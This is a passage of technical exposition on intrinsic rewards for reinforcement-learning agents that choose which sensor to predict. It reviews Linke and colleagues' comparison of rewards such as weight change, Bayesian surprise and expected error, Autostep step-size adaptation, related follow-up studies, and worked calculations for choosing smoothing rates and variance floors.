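Linke and colleagues cite sampling in proportion to variance as best for fixed targets, but they use information gain to define the best choice of action and average squared error to score agents. For the two fixed means above, the best splits under these goals are 10 to 90, 50 to 50 and 25 to 75, respectively. An agent that follows one of them perfectly could look mediocre by the other two.

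Designers have a reason to use information gain when they cannot name a goal. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) describes performance on the final task as the ultimate objective of most learners, but says it can be very hard to evaluate. The paper recommends information-theoretic methods because they don't depend on a particular task or set of test data. Information gain also stays the same if a sensor's units change, whereas squared errors can be meaningfully added only if their units are comparable.

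Even then, the designer has to say what the information should be about. MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, shows that three ways of specifying this lead to three different criteria for choosing data. He adds that all three assume the learner's hypotheses include the truth, and that this may be their main weakness. Of the four actions, D has the highest information gain if all four means count, but a reading of D is useless if the designer needs only the mean of C. Until the designer states such a goal, there is no basis for calling one signal better than another.

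## A direct comparison on constant, noisy and drifting targets

Linke and colleagues (2020) tested 14 intrinsic rewards with the same targets, prediction learners and behaviour agents. Before comparing the rewards, they decided to judge an agent by its average squared error over all targets, including the ones it rarely reads. The rewards include Bayesian surprise, expected error and one kind of prediction variance, the variance of the estimate over time. None of them uses an ensemble, so the results don't apply to ensemble disagreement.

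### The design

The comparison uses the same set-up as the four-sensor example, with one learner per target and no task reward. Each task has a single state, so an action determines only which target the agent reads. The means of drifting targets always stay between −50 and 50, and the learners do not store past readings.

Linke and colleagues compared the rewards in a single state because an agent in a larger environment can fail for reasons that have little to do with its reward. It may never find the informative places, or its learners may become unstable because they learn about one policy from data that another produced.

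Every part of the system has settings, such as the smoothing rate β of a reward or the step size α of a learner. The researchers tried more than 50,000 combinations of these settings and ran each one 200 times, for about 10 million runs in total. For each reward, they report the combination with the lowest error.

One behaviour agent is the gradient bandit, which keeps a preference number for each action and converts these numbers into probabilities of choosing each action. The other, Dynamic Thompson Sampling, keeps a belief about the average reward of each action. At each step it draws a random value from each belief and takes the action with the highest draw. An action with an uncertain reward sometimes gets a high draw, so the agent keeps trying it. Because intrinsic rewards change as the learners improve, the algorithm gradually discounts old rewards, and the uncertainty in its beliefs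 never disappears.

Four rewards did so badly that the published results omit them: absolute error, the variance of the errors, the decrease in the variance of the estimate, and a reward that counts an error only when the reading is above the estimate.

### How Autostep adjusts a learner

Each reward faced two kinds of learner on the first two tasks. One kind has a fixed step size α. The other adjusts its own α with Autostep, a method that Mahmood and colleagues published in 2012. Autostep keeps a trace, which is a running average of the learner's past errors. After each reading it does the following:

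1. It multiplies the new error by the trace. The product is positive if the learner is still missing in the same direction as before, and negative if the error has changed sign.
2. It divides the product by a slowly fading record of the largest product so far. The result lies between −1 and 1, so the units of the target don't matter.
3. It multiplies α by e^(κ × result) and caps α at 0.5.
4. It updates the trace: new trace = (1 − α) × old trace + α × error.

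The constant κ (kappa) sets how fast α can change. With κ = 0.1, one reading changes α by about 10 per cent at most. Suppose α is 0.2, the trace is 0.5 and the record in the second step is 1:

| Next error | Error × trace | New α |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.5 | 0.210 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.190 |

A learner that lags behind a drifting target misses in the same direction several times in a row, so its α climbs to the cap. On a constant target, the errors shrink to zero and α stops changing. It stays high, but this does no harm because no error is left to correct.

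On the noisy target, a learner with a large α overreacts to the noise, so its errors tend to change sign, even though independent noise is as likely to repeat its sign as to change it. For a noise variance of 1, the product of error and trace averages −0.22 when α is 0.5, −0.03 when α is 0.1 and −0.0025 when α is 0.01. Autostep therefore cuts a large step size quickly and a small one very slowly.

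Linke and colleagues found that agents with self-adjusting learners read the noisy targets for longer before moving on, because Autostep needs a fair amount of data to detect that a learner's estimate is going back and forth. They also tried two other ways of adapting the step size, AdaDelta and RMSProp, and got qualitatively similar results.

### Task one: four targets

The first task uses the same four targets as the four-sensor example (one constant, two noisy and one drifting) and lasts 50,000 steps. A good agent should come to read the drifting target most of the time. With the gradient bandit, the best settings for each reward led to these choices:

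| Reward | With a fixed step size | With Autostep | Error with Autostep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change | Distracted by noise | Drifting target | 0.108 |
| Unexpected Demon Error (UDE) | Drifting target | Drifting target | 0.109 |
| Uncertainty change | Drifting target | Drifting target | 0.110 |
| Variance of the estimate over time | Drifting target | Drifting target | Not stated |
| Bayesian surprise (approximate) | Distracted by noise | Drifting target | Not stated |
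| Expected error | Drifting target | Near uniform | Not stated |
| Error derivative | Drifting target, with more variation between runs | Near uniform | 0.124 |
| Squared error | Noisy targets | Noisy targets | 0.292 |

Uncertainty change is how much the variance of the estimate rises or falls at each reading. Error derivative compares the average squared error in two overlapping windows and rewards any difference, up or down.

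#### Why Autostep reverses the ranking

Weight change goes from a poor reward to the best one, although its formula stays the same. With a fixed α of 0.25, it averages 0.21 per reading on a noisy target and 0.10 on the drifting target if the agent reads that target at every step, so the agent prefers the noisy target. After about ten steps without a reading, the drifting target has moved so far that its next reading gives as much reward as a noisy one. This fits the behaviour Linke and colleagues describe, in which an agent keeps returning to the noisy targets and only occasionally checks the drifting one.

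With Autostep, α is 0.5 on the drifting target and 0.01 on the noisy ones. Weight change now averages 0.15 on the drifting target, about 18 times the 0.008 on the noisy ones. Approximate Bayesian surprise also improves, because it too depends on how far the learner moves its estimate.

Expected error loses its advantage, which depended on learners lagging behind the drifting target. The error derivative has the same weakness. With fixed step sizes, it favoured the drifting target more strongly when the learners were slow, but slow learners also made worse predictions.

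#### How large the differences are

The paper labels its error figures root mean squared errors, but its formula for the error has no square root. If the figures are mean squared errors, the agent rewarded for squared error had 2.7 times the mean squared error of the agent rewarded for weight change. If they are root mean squared errors, the ratio of mean squared errors is about 7.

On either reading, the sensible rewards produced similar errors. The error with weight change was only 13 per cent lower than with the error derivative, which led the agent to sample almost uniformly. Improving the learner helped much more on this task, as replacing fixed step sizes with Autostep roughly halved the error across the rewards.

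Dynamic Thompson Sampling gave qualitatively similar results, although it was less likely to settle on uniform sampling. The one notable exception was the error derivative with fixed step sizes, which no longer led the agent to the drifting target. Linke and colleagues did not find this surprising, because that reward had worked with only one pair of window lengths.

### Task two: the targets switch

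In the second task, the targets change roles after 50,000 steps. The drifting target becomes noisy, the constant target and one noisy target begin to drift, and the other noisy target becomes constant. The agent gets no signal of the change. For the remaining 100,000 steps, it should divide most of its readings equally between the two drifting targets.

With fixed step sizes, most rewards led to much the same behaviour as before, though with fewer readings of the drifting target. UDE did worse. In the first phase it gave the agent no strong preference between the drifting and constant targets, and in the second the agent concentrated on only one of the two drifting targets. (The arXiv version describes this as correct behaviour, but the journal manuscript changes the word to "incorrectly".)

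The divisor in UDE is a likely cause, because it is calculated over a target's whole history. Suppose both drifting targets now have a running average error of 0.3, but the long-run standard deviation of the errors is 1 for the target that used to be noisy and 0.5 for the other. UDE is then 0.3 for the first and 0.6 for the second, although both deserve the same attention.

With Autostep, weight change and surprise again led to near-ideal behaviour, but expected error and the error derivative did not. Autostep had left α high on the constant target, so the learner there could follow the drift as soon as it began. The learner on the formerly noisy target had to raise its α first. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.5 takes at least 40 readings with κ = 0.1 and at least 390 with κ = 0.01. A self-adjusting learner can recover from a change, but only if the agent still reads the target often enough.

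### Task three: one target jumps

The last task has eight targets:

- three noisy ones, with variances of 0.1, 0.5 and 1
- two constant ones
- a slow drifting one, with a drift variance of 0.01 per step
- a fast drifting one, with a drift variance of 0.05 per step
- one that jumps

Both drifting targets also have noise with a variance of 0.01. At each step, the jumping target has a 0.5 per cent chance of moving by about 10. It climbs in these jumps to 50, then descends to −50, and repeats.

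Linke and colleagues ran this task 400 times for each reward, using only Autostep, and added an agent that chooses uniformly at random. They left out squared error and error reduction (the fall in absolute error since the last reading) because both had failed on the earlier tasks.

The agent rewarded for weight change learned faster than any other and finished with the lowest error. It first read the constant targets, whose initial errors were large, and then spent a while on the two noisiest ones. By the end it read the jumping target most often, followed by the two drifting ones.

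Approximate Bayesian surprise and the variance of the estimate led the agent to choose the jumping target almost 100 per cent of the time, and both did worse than random choice. With UDE, the agent favoured the right three targets but gave the jumping one too much weight, so its error was rising towards the end. With uncertainty change, the agent also overvalued the jumping target at first but recovered later. With expected error, it favoured the noisiest targets for a long time before it preferred the jumping one. A reward for changes in α itself did no better than random choice.

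#### Why surprise and variance overvalue jumps

The jumping target is worth reading often, but some of the rewards for reading it are too high. The table below gives calculated average rewards for an agent that reads a target at every step, with α at 0.5. In these calculations, the jumping target has no noise, and the belief used to compute Bayesian surprise stays at its minimum variance of 0.01, which can happen when the running averages have a long memory.

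| Target | Weight change | Approximate Bayesian surprise (nats) | Variance of the estimate, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping | 0.05 | 8.4 | 2.3 |
| Fast drifting | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Slow drifting | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

After a jump of 10, the learner moves its estimate by 5, then 2.5, then 1.25 and so on. These moves add up to 10, or an average of 0.05 over the 200 steps between jumps. Surprise with a fixed variance depends on the squares of the moves, which add up to about 33. Squaring gives large moves much more weight, so the jumping target ranks first by surprise even though it ranks last by average move size.

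The variance of the estimate also squares distances, and a jump affects it for longer. With β = 0.1, the reward stays above the fast drifting target's for nearly 60 readings after a jump, long after the estimate has caught up.

The gradient bandit can turn this preference into a near-certainty. When the estimate moves by 5 and the belief has a variance of 0.01, the surprise is 25 ÷ 0.02, or 1,250 nats. Suppose all eight actions start with equal preferences, the average reward so far is close to 0, and the behaviour agent uses the smallest step size in the study, about 0.004. That one reading then raises the probability of choosing the jumping target from 12.5 to 95 per cent. Rewarding the weight change of 5 instead would raise it to only 12.7 per cent. Once the agent has almost stopped reading the drifting targets, its estimates rarely reflect how far they have moved.

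Weight change doesn't produce this lock-in, and it also depends on how often the agent reads each target. If the agent reads all three moving targets once every ten steps, weight change averages 0.50 on the jumping target, 0.33 on the fast drifting one and 0.15 on the slow one. The agent came to prefer them in the same order. Reading the jumping target more often lowers the reward from each reading, which makes the other two more attractive.

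Linke and colleagues attribute the failure of Bayesian surprise to their assumption that every target is Gaussian, which doesn't suit a target that stays constant and then jumps. They also designed the task to mislead rewards based on variance. The result shows that these rewards can fail badly on such targets, but a designer still has to judge how likely they are in practice.

#### What a good mix looks like

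Linke and colleagues could not say whether the behaviour under weight change was optimal, but a rough calculation gives an estimate of the best division of readings. For learners with α = 0.5, the squared error on a moving target is roughly proportional to its average squared movement per step, divided by how often the agent reads it. The total squared error over the three moving targets is then lowest when the agent reads each in proportion to the square root of its average squared movement. The jumping target would get about 69 per cent of the readings, the fast drifting one 22 per cent and the slow one 10 per cent, leaving aside occasional checks on the other five.

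The sum of squared errors is about 1.4 with that mix and about 7 if the agent reads all eight targets equally. If it spends 99 per cent of its readings on the jumping target and splits the rest evenly, the sum is about 57. The agent is therefore right to prefer the jumping target, but reading it almost exclusively is much worse than reading all the targets equally.

### Better learners or better rewards

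Linke and colleagues conclude that designers should improve the prediction learners and keep the intrinsic reward simple, ideally with no settings of its own. Earlier work had mostly built more complicated rewards to prevent bad behaviour. Their results support the conclusion for tasks like these. Autostep reduced errors in all cases, weight change led to good behaviour on all three tasks once the learners adjusted themselves, and three values of κ each led the agent to the drifting target on task one.

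Autostep partly moves the tuning problem from the reward into the learner, since κ still needs a value. But the learner needs a suitable step size anyway to predict well, whereas a smoothing rate in the reward doesn't improve the predictions.

The best settings were chosen by measuring errors against the true means, which an agent outside a simulation can't do. The published results therefore show how well each reward can do after extensive tuning, not on a first attempt. This makes the failures more convincing than the successes, because squared error still failed with the best of many settings. Tuning also favours rewards with more settings to tune. Weight change has none, so this advantage doesn't explain its lead on task three. The difference between 0.108 and 0.109 on task one is too small to show whether weight change or UDE is better.

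Task three doesn't show that weight change is better than Bayesian surprise in general. The poor result for Bayesian surprise applies only to the makeshift belief that the agent attached to an ordinary learner. A true Bayesian learner whose model allowed for rare jumps would update its beliefs differently, and the study doesn't test one.

The targets are also independent, so observing one never helps predict another. On a robot, a single movement can inform many predictions, and the best action may be one that helps several learners a little. The targets also share a single scale, so the learners' weight changes can be compared directly. Linke and colleagues expected their approach to extend to larger systems but said they could not know whether it would work well there.

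### Follow-up work with many states

The original Autostep suits learners that predict the next reading. Many reinforcement learning systems instead predict a sum of future values, with later values counting for less. *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2019) extends Autostep to such predictions. Its algorithm gives each of the learner's weights its own step size and shrinks the step sizes when an update would otherwise overshoot.

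*Continual Auxiliary Task Learning* (McLeod, Lo and colleagues, 2022) puts the same kinds of target into a T-shaped maze. Two of the maze's four goals return constant values, one returns noisy values and one returns a value that drifts. For each goal, a learner predicts what an agent would collect by taking the fastest route there. One action can now improve several predictions, so the agent's reward is the sum of the weight changes over all learners.

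They compared two kinds of learner. A Tree-Backup learner stores its predictions directly. When the value at a goal changes, it has to revise its predictions for the positions along the route. The other kind splits each prediction in two:

prediction = where the route leads × what the agent finds there

The first part is a set of successor features, which summarise the places the agent will pass through. They don't change when the value at a goal drifts, so the learner can learn them slowly and accurately. The second part is a simple estimate of the current values, which the learner can update quickly.

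With successor features, the agent came to prefer the drifting goal, as it should. With Tree-Backup learners, it concentrated on the noisy goal instead. Both learners adjusted their step sizes automatically, and the reward was weight change in both cases, so automatic adjustment alone was not enough to prevent this. The result supports the advice to improve the learner but makes that advice harder to follow, because a designer may have to restructure the learner as well as tune its step size.

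Replay, a common technique of storing old experience and learning from it again, made the Tree-Backup learners worse because the old values were out of date. It helped the other learners, which used it only for the successor features. But in those learners, small errors in the estimated values add up over a whole route if positions along it share features with the goal. McLeod and colleagues designed the features by hand to avoid this.

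They also tested the system on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. One learner made predictions about reaching the top of the left hill and another about the right. Agents rewarded for weight change reached both hilltops far more often than an agent that acted at random. The better of these agents, which chose its actions using successor features, also gathered data that led to much more accurate predictions.

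Each of these experiments averaged results over 30 runs and used weight change as the only intrinsic reward. McLeod and colleagues chose it because of the earlier comparison and because it worked well in their own tests. They did not check whether surprise, variance or expected error would rank differently in a maze. They also point out that an agent with many states has to find the places where it can learn before any of these rewards can guide it, and that weight change doesn't solve this problem.

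## Choosing the smoothing rate

Expected error, the variance of the estimate over time and approximate Bayesian surprise each have a smoothing rate, and changing it can change which sensor gets the highest reward. Weight change, the reward that McLeod and colleagues used in the maze, has none. The calculations in this section use the four-sensor example, with a noise variance of 1 on the noisy sensors and a drift variance of 0.1 on the drifting one. Unless stated otherwise, the agent reads the sensor in question at every step.

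### Why averaging can reverse a ranking

For a learner with α = 0.1, the signed errors have a variance of 1.05 on a noisy sensor and 0.53 on the drifting one, so an agent rewarded for the size of each error would prefer the noisy sensor. If the agent first averages the signed errors with β = 0.1, the average has a variance of 0.03 on the noisy sensor and 0.26 on the drifting one, so the agent would prefer the drifting sensor.

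The reason is how the errors follow one another. On the drifting sensor, each update removes a tenth of the error, and then the sensor moves again:

next error = (1 − α) × error + new drift

Nine tenths of an error remains at the next reading and 81 per cent at the one after, so errors k readings apart have a correlation of 0.9^k. On the noisy sensor, each reading pulls the estimate slightly towards itself, so the next error is slightly more likely to have the opposite sign. Consecutive errors have a correlation of −0.05, which shrinks in size by a tenth with each additional reading between them.

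The variance of the running average depends on these correlations:

variance of average = β ÷ (2 − β) × variance of errors × (1 + 2S)

S is the sum of the correlations over all gaps k, each multiplied by (1 − β)^k. S is 9.53 for the drifting sensor and 0.526 for the noisy one, so the variances are 0.0526 × 0.526 × 9.53 = 0.26 and 0.0526 × 1.053 × 0.526 = 0.03, respectively.

Most of the terms cancel in the ratio of the two variances:

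drifting ÷ noisy = drift variance × (1 + (1 − α)(1 − β)) ÷ (2 × α × β × noise variance)

With no averaging (β = 1) the ratio is 0.5, and with β = 0.1 it is 9. The drifting sensor leads at any β below 0.66 if α is 0.1, but only below 0.14 if α is 0.5, because a faster learner leaves less error to accumulate.

### Why the longest memory is not the best

By this formula, a smaller β is always better, but a smaller β also takes longer to forget errors that the learner has already corrected. Suppose the constant sensor starts 25 away from the learner's estimate, the average distance in Linke and colleagues' task if estimates start at 0. With α = 0.1, the errors all have the same sign and add up to 250 as the estimate converges to the sensor's value.

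The final version of the study corrects the running average for starting at 0. With a very small β, the corrected average is almost the plain average of all errors so far, which is 250/n after n readings, so the agent keeps getting a reward for a sensor it has fully learned.

| β | Expected error, drifting ÷ noisy | Readings before the constant sensor falls below the drifting one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 37 |
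| 0.1 | 3.0 | 57 |
| 0.01 | 9.7 | 280 |
| 0.001 | 31 | 1,500 |

With fixed step sizes, Linke and colleagues got the lowest error using a short averaging window. They explain that errors on the drifting target more consistently have the same sign. That explains why averaging helps, but it would favour a long window even more. The table suggests that a short window worked best because it already separates drift from noise and drops old errors on the constant target soonest.

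An earlier version of the paper instead said that other window lengths made expected error and Unexpected Demon Error (UDE) focus on the noisy targets. The formula doesn't support this for expected error. At β = 0.1, the largest value in the sweep, the drifting target has the highest expected error for every fixed step size tested, and the gap widens as β falls.

### Why no tested value worked with self-adjusting learners

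Linke and colleagues plotted expected error for six values of β between 10⁻⁷ and 0.1, using Autostep to adjust each learner's step size. The agent preferred the constant target with the four smallest values and the noisy targets with the two largest. It did not prefer the drifting target with any of them.

Both effects are visible if α is 0.5 on the constant and drifting sensors and 0.01 on the noisy ones:

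| β | Expected error, noisy | Expected error, drifting | Readings before the constant sensor loses first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 34 |
| 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.036 | 250 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 1,500 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.004 | 5,400 |

At the two larger smoothing rates, the constant sensor soon falls behind, but the noisy sensors rank above the drifting one because the learner follows the drift with little lag. At the smaller rates, the drifting sensor overtakes the noisy ones, but the constant sensor stays ahead of them all for a long time.

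At both β = 0.001 and β = 0.0001, the constant sensor should lose its lead well before the end of the 50,000-step task, yet the agent in the experiment still preferred it. The behaviour agent probably contributes to this, because it forms its first preferences from rewards as large as 25, and later reward differences of about 0.01 change them very slowly.

Linke and colleagues say only that no β "amongst our set" worked. In these calculations, the drifting sensor's expected error exceeds that of the noisy sensors once β falls below about 0.0065, which lies between two of the plotted values. At β = 0.003 it would be about 1.3 times theirs, and the constant sensor would lose its lead after several hundred readings. A finer sweep might therefore find a usable β, though the margin would be narrow.

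The ranking also depends on how often the agent reads the drifting sensor. If the agent reads it only every fourth step, the drift variance between readings is 0.4 instead of 0.1, and the expected error doubles. At β = 0.1 it rises to 0.22, above the noisy sensors' 0.18. The drifting sensor is therefore more rewarding the less often the agent reads it, which may be why the best settings for expected error led to nearly uniform sampling.

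### The window for variance of the estimate

The variance of the estimate over time depends on the gap between the estimate and its running average. For a fixed step size, that gap is directly related to expected error:

estimate − average of earlier estimates = (α ÷ β) × running average of signed errors

In the earlier example with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, two errors of 1.0 and 0.8 produced a running average of 0.17. The estimate was then 2.9 and the average of earlier estimates was 2.05, a difference of 0.85, which is five times 0.17. If all learners have the same α, the drifting-to-noisy ratio is therefore the same as for the variance of the averaged errors. With α = 0.5 the rewards settle at these average values:

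| β | Variance of the estimate, noisy | Variance of the estimate, drifting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 4.9 |

A short window favours noise. A long one favours drift, because a hundred steps of drift typically carry the sensor about 3 units away.

Linke and colleagues found that a long window worked best for this reward. The agent spent somewhat longer on the constant and noisy targets before it settled on the drifting one, which is consistent with the first large movements of the estimates staying in the window.

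The factor α ÷ β also explains why this reward still worked with Autostep when expected error did not. A step size of 0.5 on the drifting sensor and 0.01 on the noisy ones multiplies the ratio of variances by 50², or 2,500. At β = 0.1, the variance of the estimate is about 950 times as high on the drifting sensor as on a noisy one.

### How forgetting affects Bayesian surprise

In approximate Bayesian surprise, the decayed count of readings levels off at 1/β, so the variance of the belief about a noisy sensor never falls much below β times the noise variance. By the Gaussian formula for information gain, the next reading is then worth

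½ ln(1 + β), or about β/2 nats

At β = 0.1, forgetting gives the agent a reward of about 0.05 nats per reading for as long as it keeps reading pure noise. Over 50,000 readings the total is about 2,400 nats. A learner that forgot nothing would collect only about 5.4 nats in total from all the readings after its first.

The figure of β/2 applies when the learner's step size equals β. In the approximation, the estimate moves at the learner's own α, and the estimated noise variance comes from the learner's errors. Before the minimum on the belief's variance takes effect, the average reward is roughly

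α² ÷ (2 × β × (1 − α))

Neither the noise variance nor the drift variance appears. Larger sensor errors move the estimate further, but they also widen the learner's belief, and the two effects cancel. If every learner has the same fixed α, the reward barely distinguishes drift from noise at any β.

Lowering β can increase the reward for noise. With α = 0.1, the reward for a noisy reading is about 0.06 nats at β = 0.1 and about 0.5 at β = 0.01, because the belief becomes narrower while the estimate moves just as far. Once the minimum variance applies to both sensors, the noisy one produces more reward because its errors are larger. This is consistent with the finding that noise distracted an agent rewarded for surprise when step sizes were fixed. Autostep fixes the problem by adjusting α, which makes the reward thousands of times larger on the drifting sensor than on the noisy ones.

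### Better choices from a worse learner

The ratio for expected error has α in its denominator, so slowing the learner has much the same effect as lengthening the memory. Linke and colleagues saw this with UDE and fixed step sizes on the task in which the targets switch roles:

| Reward | Step size α | Choice of targets | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDE | 0.0078 | Closer to ideal | 1.376 |
| UDE | 0.25 | Further from ideal | 0.313 |
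| Error derivative | 0.0078 | Somewhat similar to ideal | 0.650 |
| Error derivative | 0.25 | Uniform | 0.300 |

The slow learner makes drift easy to detect because it follows the drifting target badly. Even if the agent reads the target at every step, the expected squared lag is 6.4 at α = 0.0078, compared with 0.23 at α = 0.25. A fast learner with uniform sampling therefore had less than half the error of a slow learner with nearly ideal sampling.

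In the sweep of β for UDE on the same task, low error and good choices also did not coincide. With a large β, the agent strongly preferred the drifting target before the switch, but afterwards it read mainly one of the two new drifting targets. A smaller β gave the lowest error, although the agent read the constant target too often before the switch and a noisy one too often after it.

### Two windows instead of one

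The error derivative compares the average squared errors of two windows, so it needs two settings instead of one: the length of the windows and the shift between them. On the first task with fixed step sizes, only the combination of a length of 1,000 and a shift of 100 led the agent to the drifting target. Linke and colleagues describe this as one of twelve combinations, although their plot shows fifteen.

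The errors that both windows share cancel out, so the reward compares only the newest errors with the oldest. With a shift of 100, these are two groups of 100 squared errors each. The two groups can differ a great deal on the drifting target because neighbouring errors tend to be large or small together, while on a noisy target large and small errors mostly balance out within each group. With α = 0.031, the value that gave this reward its lowest error, the typical difference is about eight times as large on the drifting target as on the noisy one. With a window length of 5 and a shift of 1, it is slightly larger on the noisy target.

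The drawback of the long window is that the reward is zero until both windows are full, so the agent samples uniformly for the first 1,000 steps. The setting also stopped working when Linke and colleagues changed other parts of the system. No combination worked with Autostep, and none worked with fixed step sizes on the switching task. With Autostep's step sizes, the typical difference at the previously successful setting is about six times as large on a noisy target as on the drifting one.

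### Does Autostep only hide the tuning?

Weight change avoids all these windows, but Linke and colleagues raise the objection that Autostep may simply hide the tuning problem. They respond by varying its meta learning rate, κ. The agent came to prefer the drifting target with κ at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, though more slowly at the smaller values.

This is good evidence that κ is easier to set than β on this task, but it covers only a tenfold range, and the targets all use the same scale. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) shows why scale could matter. It tests IDBD, the 1992 method from which Autostep descends, on a problem in which the correct weights flip between a positive and a negative value. As the size of the weights varied from 0.1 to 10, IDBD's best meta step size shifted by five orders of magnitude, but the best fixed step size for an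 ordinary learner didn't change.

Mahmood and colleagues designed Autostep to remove this sensitivity. Degris and colleagues describe it as a tuning-free extension of IDBD but don't test it. Some tuning remains in practice. McLeod and colleagues still swept both the initial step size and the meta step size, and they used the same meta step size for the behaviour agent and the prediction learners.

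The method used to adjust the step size also matters. RMSProp, a common alternative, divides each update by the recent size of the errors. Linke and colleagues got qualitatively similar results with it, but Degris and colleagues found that it moved the step size in the wrong direction on a target with constant noise and a rate of drift that changed every 50,000 steps. Faster drift produced larger errors, so RMSProp lowered the step size when it should have raised it. In the same test, IDBD kept the step size close to the best value.

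The two findings are compatible. RMSProp slows the right learners in the four-sensor task because the noisy sensors produce the largest errors there, but it would slow the wrong ones if drift produced the largest errors. The objection is therefore partly right, since a designer still has to choose a suitable method and check its settings.

### A procedure for choosing β

These results suggest the following procedure for expected error. It requires a simulation, or sensors whose behaviour the designer already knows.

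1. **Set the learner first, by its prediction error.** For a target with both noise and drift, Degris and colleagues give a formula for the best step size, which they credit to Sutton (1981). If r is the drift variance divided by the noise variance, then α = (−r + √(r² + 4r)) ÷ 2. This gives 0.27 when r is 0.1 and 0.095 when r is 0.01. A self-adjusting learner should end up near these values.
2. **Record the signed errors while the agent reads all targets in rotation.** The designer can compute the reward for any β from this one record, without running the agent again.
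3. **Find the upper limit.** Start at β = 1 and reduce it by about a factor of three each time, until every drifting target ranks clearly above every noisy one. A twofold lead leaves some room for error.
4. **Find the lower limit.** For each remaining β, count how many readings it takes for a constant target to fall below the drifting ones, then multiply by the number of steps between readings. With four targets in rotation, 1,500 readings take 6,000 steps. Reject any β that takes up too much of the run, or that responds more slowly than the targets change roles.
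5. **Choose the largest β between the limits.** It has the shortest memory of those that separate drift from noise. If no value satisfies both limits, try the variance of the estimate or weight change before searching a finer grid.
6. **Repeat the check with different reading rates.** Record the errors again with the drifting targets read at nearly every step, and then only rarely. If the ranking reverses between the two, the agent is unlikely to settle on the right targets.
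7. **Run the whole agent with the chosen β and a few values on either side.** Compare the average prediction error over all targets as well as the actions. The UDE results show that an agent can choose its targets well and still predict them badly.

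## Choosing thresholds, floors and scale

The procedure for choosing β assumes that all the sensors share a scale. On a robot, one sensor may report battery current in amperes and another wheel position in millimetres. If a designer multiplies every reading of one sensor by 10, the rewards for that sensor change by different amounts:

| Reward | After multiplying the readings by 10 |
|---|---|
| Expected error, absolute error, weight change | 10 times as large |
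| Squared error, all three kinds of prediction variance | 100 times as large |
| Exact Bayesian surprise | Unchanged |
| Unexpected Demon Error (UDE) | Unchanged, apart from the effect of a small constant |
| Conditional Information Gain (CIG) | Higher by ln 100, or 4.6, at every step |

Changing a sensor's units doesn't change the exact surprise, because the learner's belief rescales along with the readings. In the worked example with one sensor, the belief started with a variance of 1, a reading of 2 moved its mean by 1, and the surprise was 0.597 nats. In units a tenth of the size, the variance starts at 100, the reading is 20, the mean moves by 10, and the surprise is still 0.597 nats. An agent rewarded for prediction variance would get 100 times as much reward from the rescaled sensor, although it has no more to learn from it than before.

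### The variance floor

Approximate Bayesian surprise loses this invariance because Linke and colleagues keep the variance of the belief at or above 0.01. They need some minimum because the surprise formula divides by this variance, and the estimated noise variance of a constant sensor falls to zero.

If the noise variance is 1, the floor takes effect once the decayed count of readings passes 100. Since that count levels off at 1/β, this happens only when β is below 0.01. From then on the belief's variance no longer changes, and the surprise reduces to

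surprise = (change in estimate)² ÷ (2 × 0.01) = 50 × (weight change)²

The result now depends on the units. Suppose β is 0.001, the count has reached 1,000, and a reading moves the estimate by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The table shows this same event in three different units:

| Noise variance | Belief variance before the floor | After the floor | Change in estimate | Surprise (nats) |
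|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |

Without the floor, the surprise would be 5 nats in every row.

The floor also makes the choice of β matter less. Four of the study's six smoothing rates are below 0.01, and on a sensor with a noise variance of 1 these four all lead to the same formula after roughly the first hundred readings. The floor takes effect sooner on the drifting sensor. A learner with α = 0.5 follows that sensor so closely that its estimated noise variance is only about 0.07, so the floor applies from a count of 7, which every tested β reaches.

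A designer can restore the invariance by giving each sensor its own floor. For a noisy sensor, the floor can be a fixed fraction of the noise variance, which has the same effect as capping the count. For a sensor without noise, it can be the square of the smallest change that matters. For example, a floor of 0.01 suits a thermometer if differences below 0.1 degrees are unimportant.

### Tolerance and the constant in UDE

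Linke and colleagues also list a setting called "Bayesian Surprise Tolerance", for which they tried 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001. Their formula for the reward contains no such constant, so it is unclear what the setting controlled. It may be a small number that the code adds to a variance to avoid dividing by zero. If so, it makes little difference, since adding even 0.001 to a variance of 0.01 lowers the surprise by only 9 per cent. But if it replaced the floor, the reward would be between 500 and 50,000 times the squared weight change instead of 50 times. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the code.

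The constant in UDE's divisor, 0.000001 in the same study, prevents division by zero. If a learner starts with the correct estimate for a sensor whose value never changes, the average error and the standard deviation are both zero, and the constant makes the reward 0 instead of undefined.

More often, the average error and its spread both shrink towards zero without reaching it, and their ratio depends on how the agent measures the spread. UDE's standard deviation covers the learner's whole history, so it falls slowly. Suppose a sensor's constant reading is 25 away from the learner's initial estimate, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. After 50 readings, the average error is about 0.03 and the standard deviation is still about 4, so UDE is only 0.008.

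A designer might prefer a standard deviation that covers only recent errors, so that the agent can respond when targets switch roles. If β = 0.1 for both the average and the spread, and the learner is slow (α = 0.01), both shrink by 1 per cent per reading. Their ratio stays at about 9.4, more than 50 times the 0.18 for a noisy sensor, until the error falls to about 0.00001, which takes about 1,500 readings from a starting error of 25.

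A larger constant prevents this. If the constant is 0.1, an error of 0.01 gives a UDE of only 0.11. But the constant has the same units as the sensor, so a large one makes UDE depend on scale again.

### Rescaling the reward

The size of an intrinsic reward matters even when the agent has no task reward. For the gradient bandit, multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect as multiplying the step size by 10. Dynamic Thompson Sampling sets its initial estimate of every action's average reward to 100, which is deliberately high so that the agent tries them all. An estimate of 100 is high when the reward is weight change, but Bayesian surprise can exceed 1,000 nats after a large jump.

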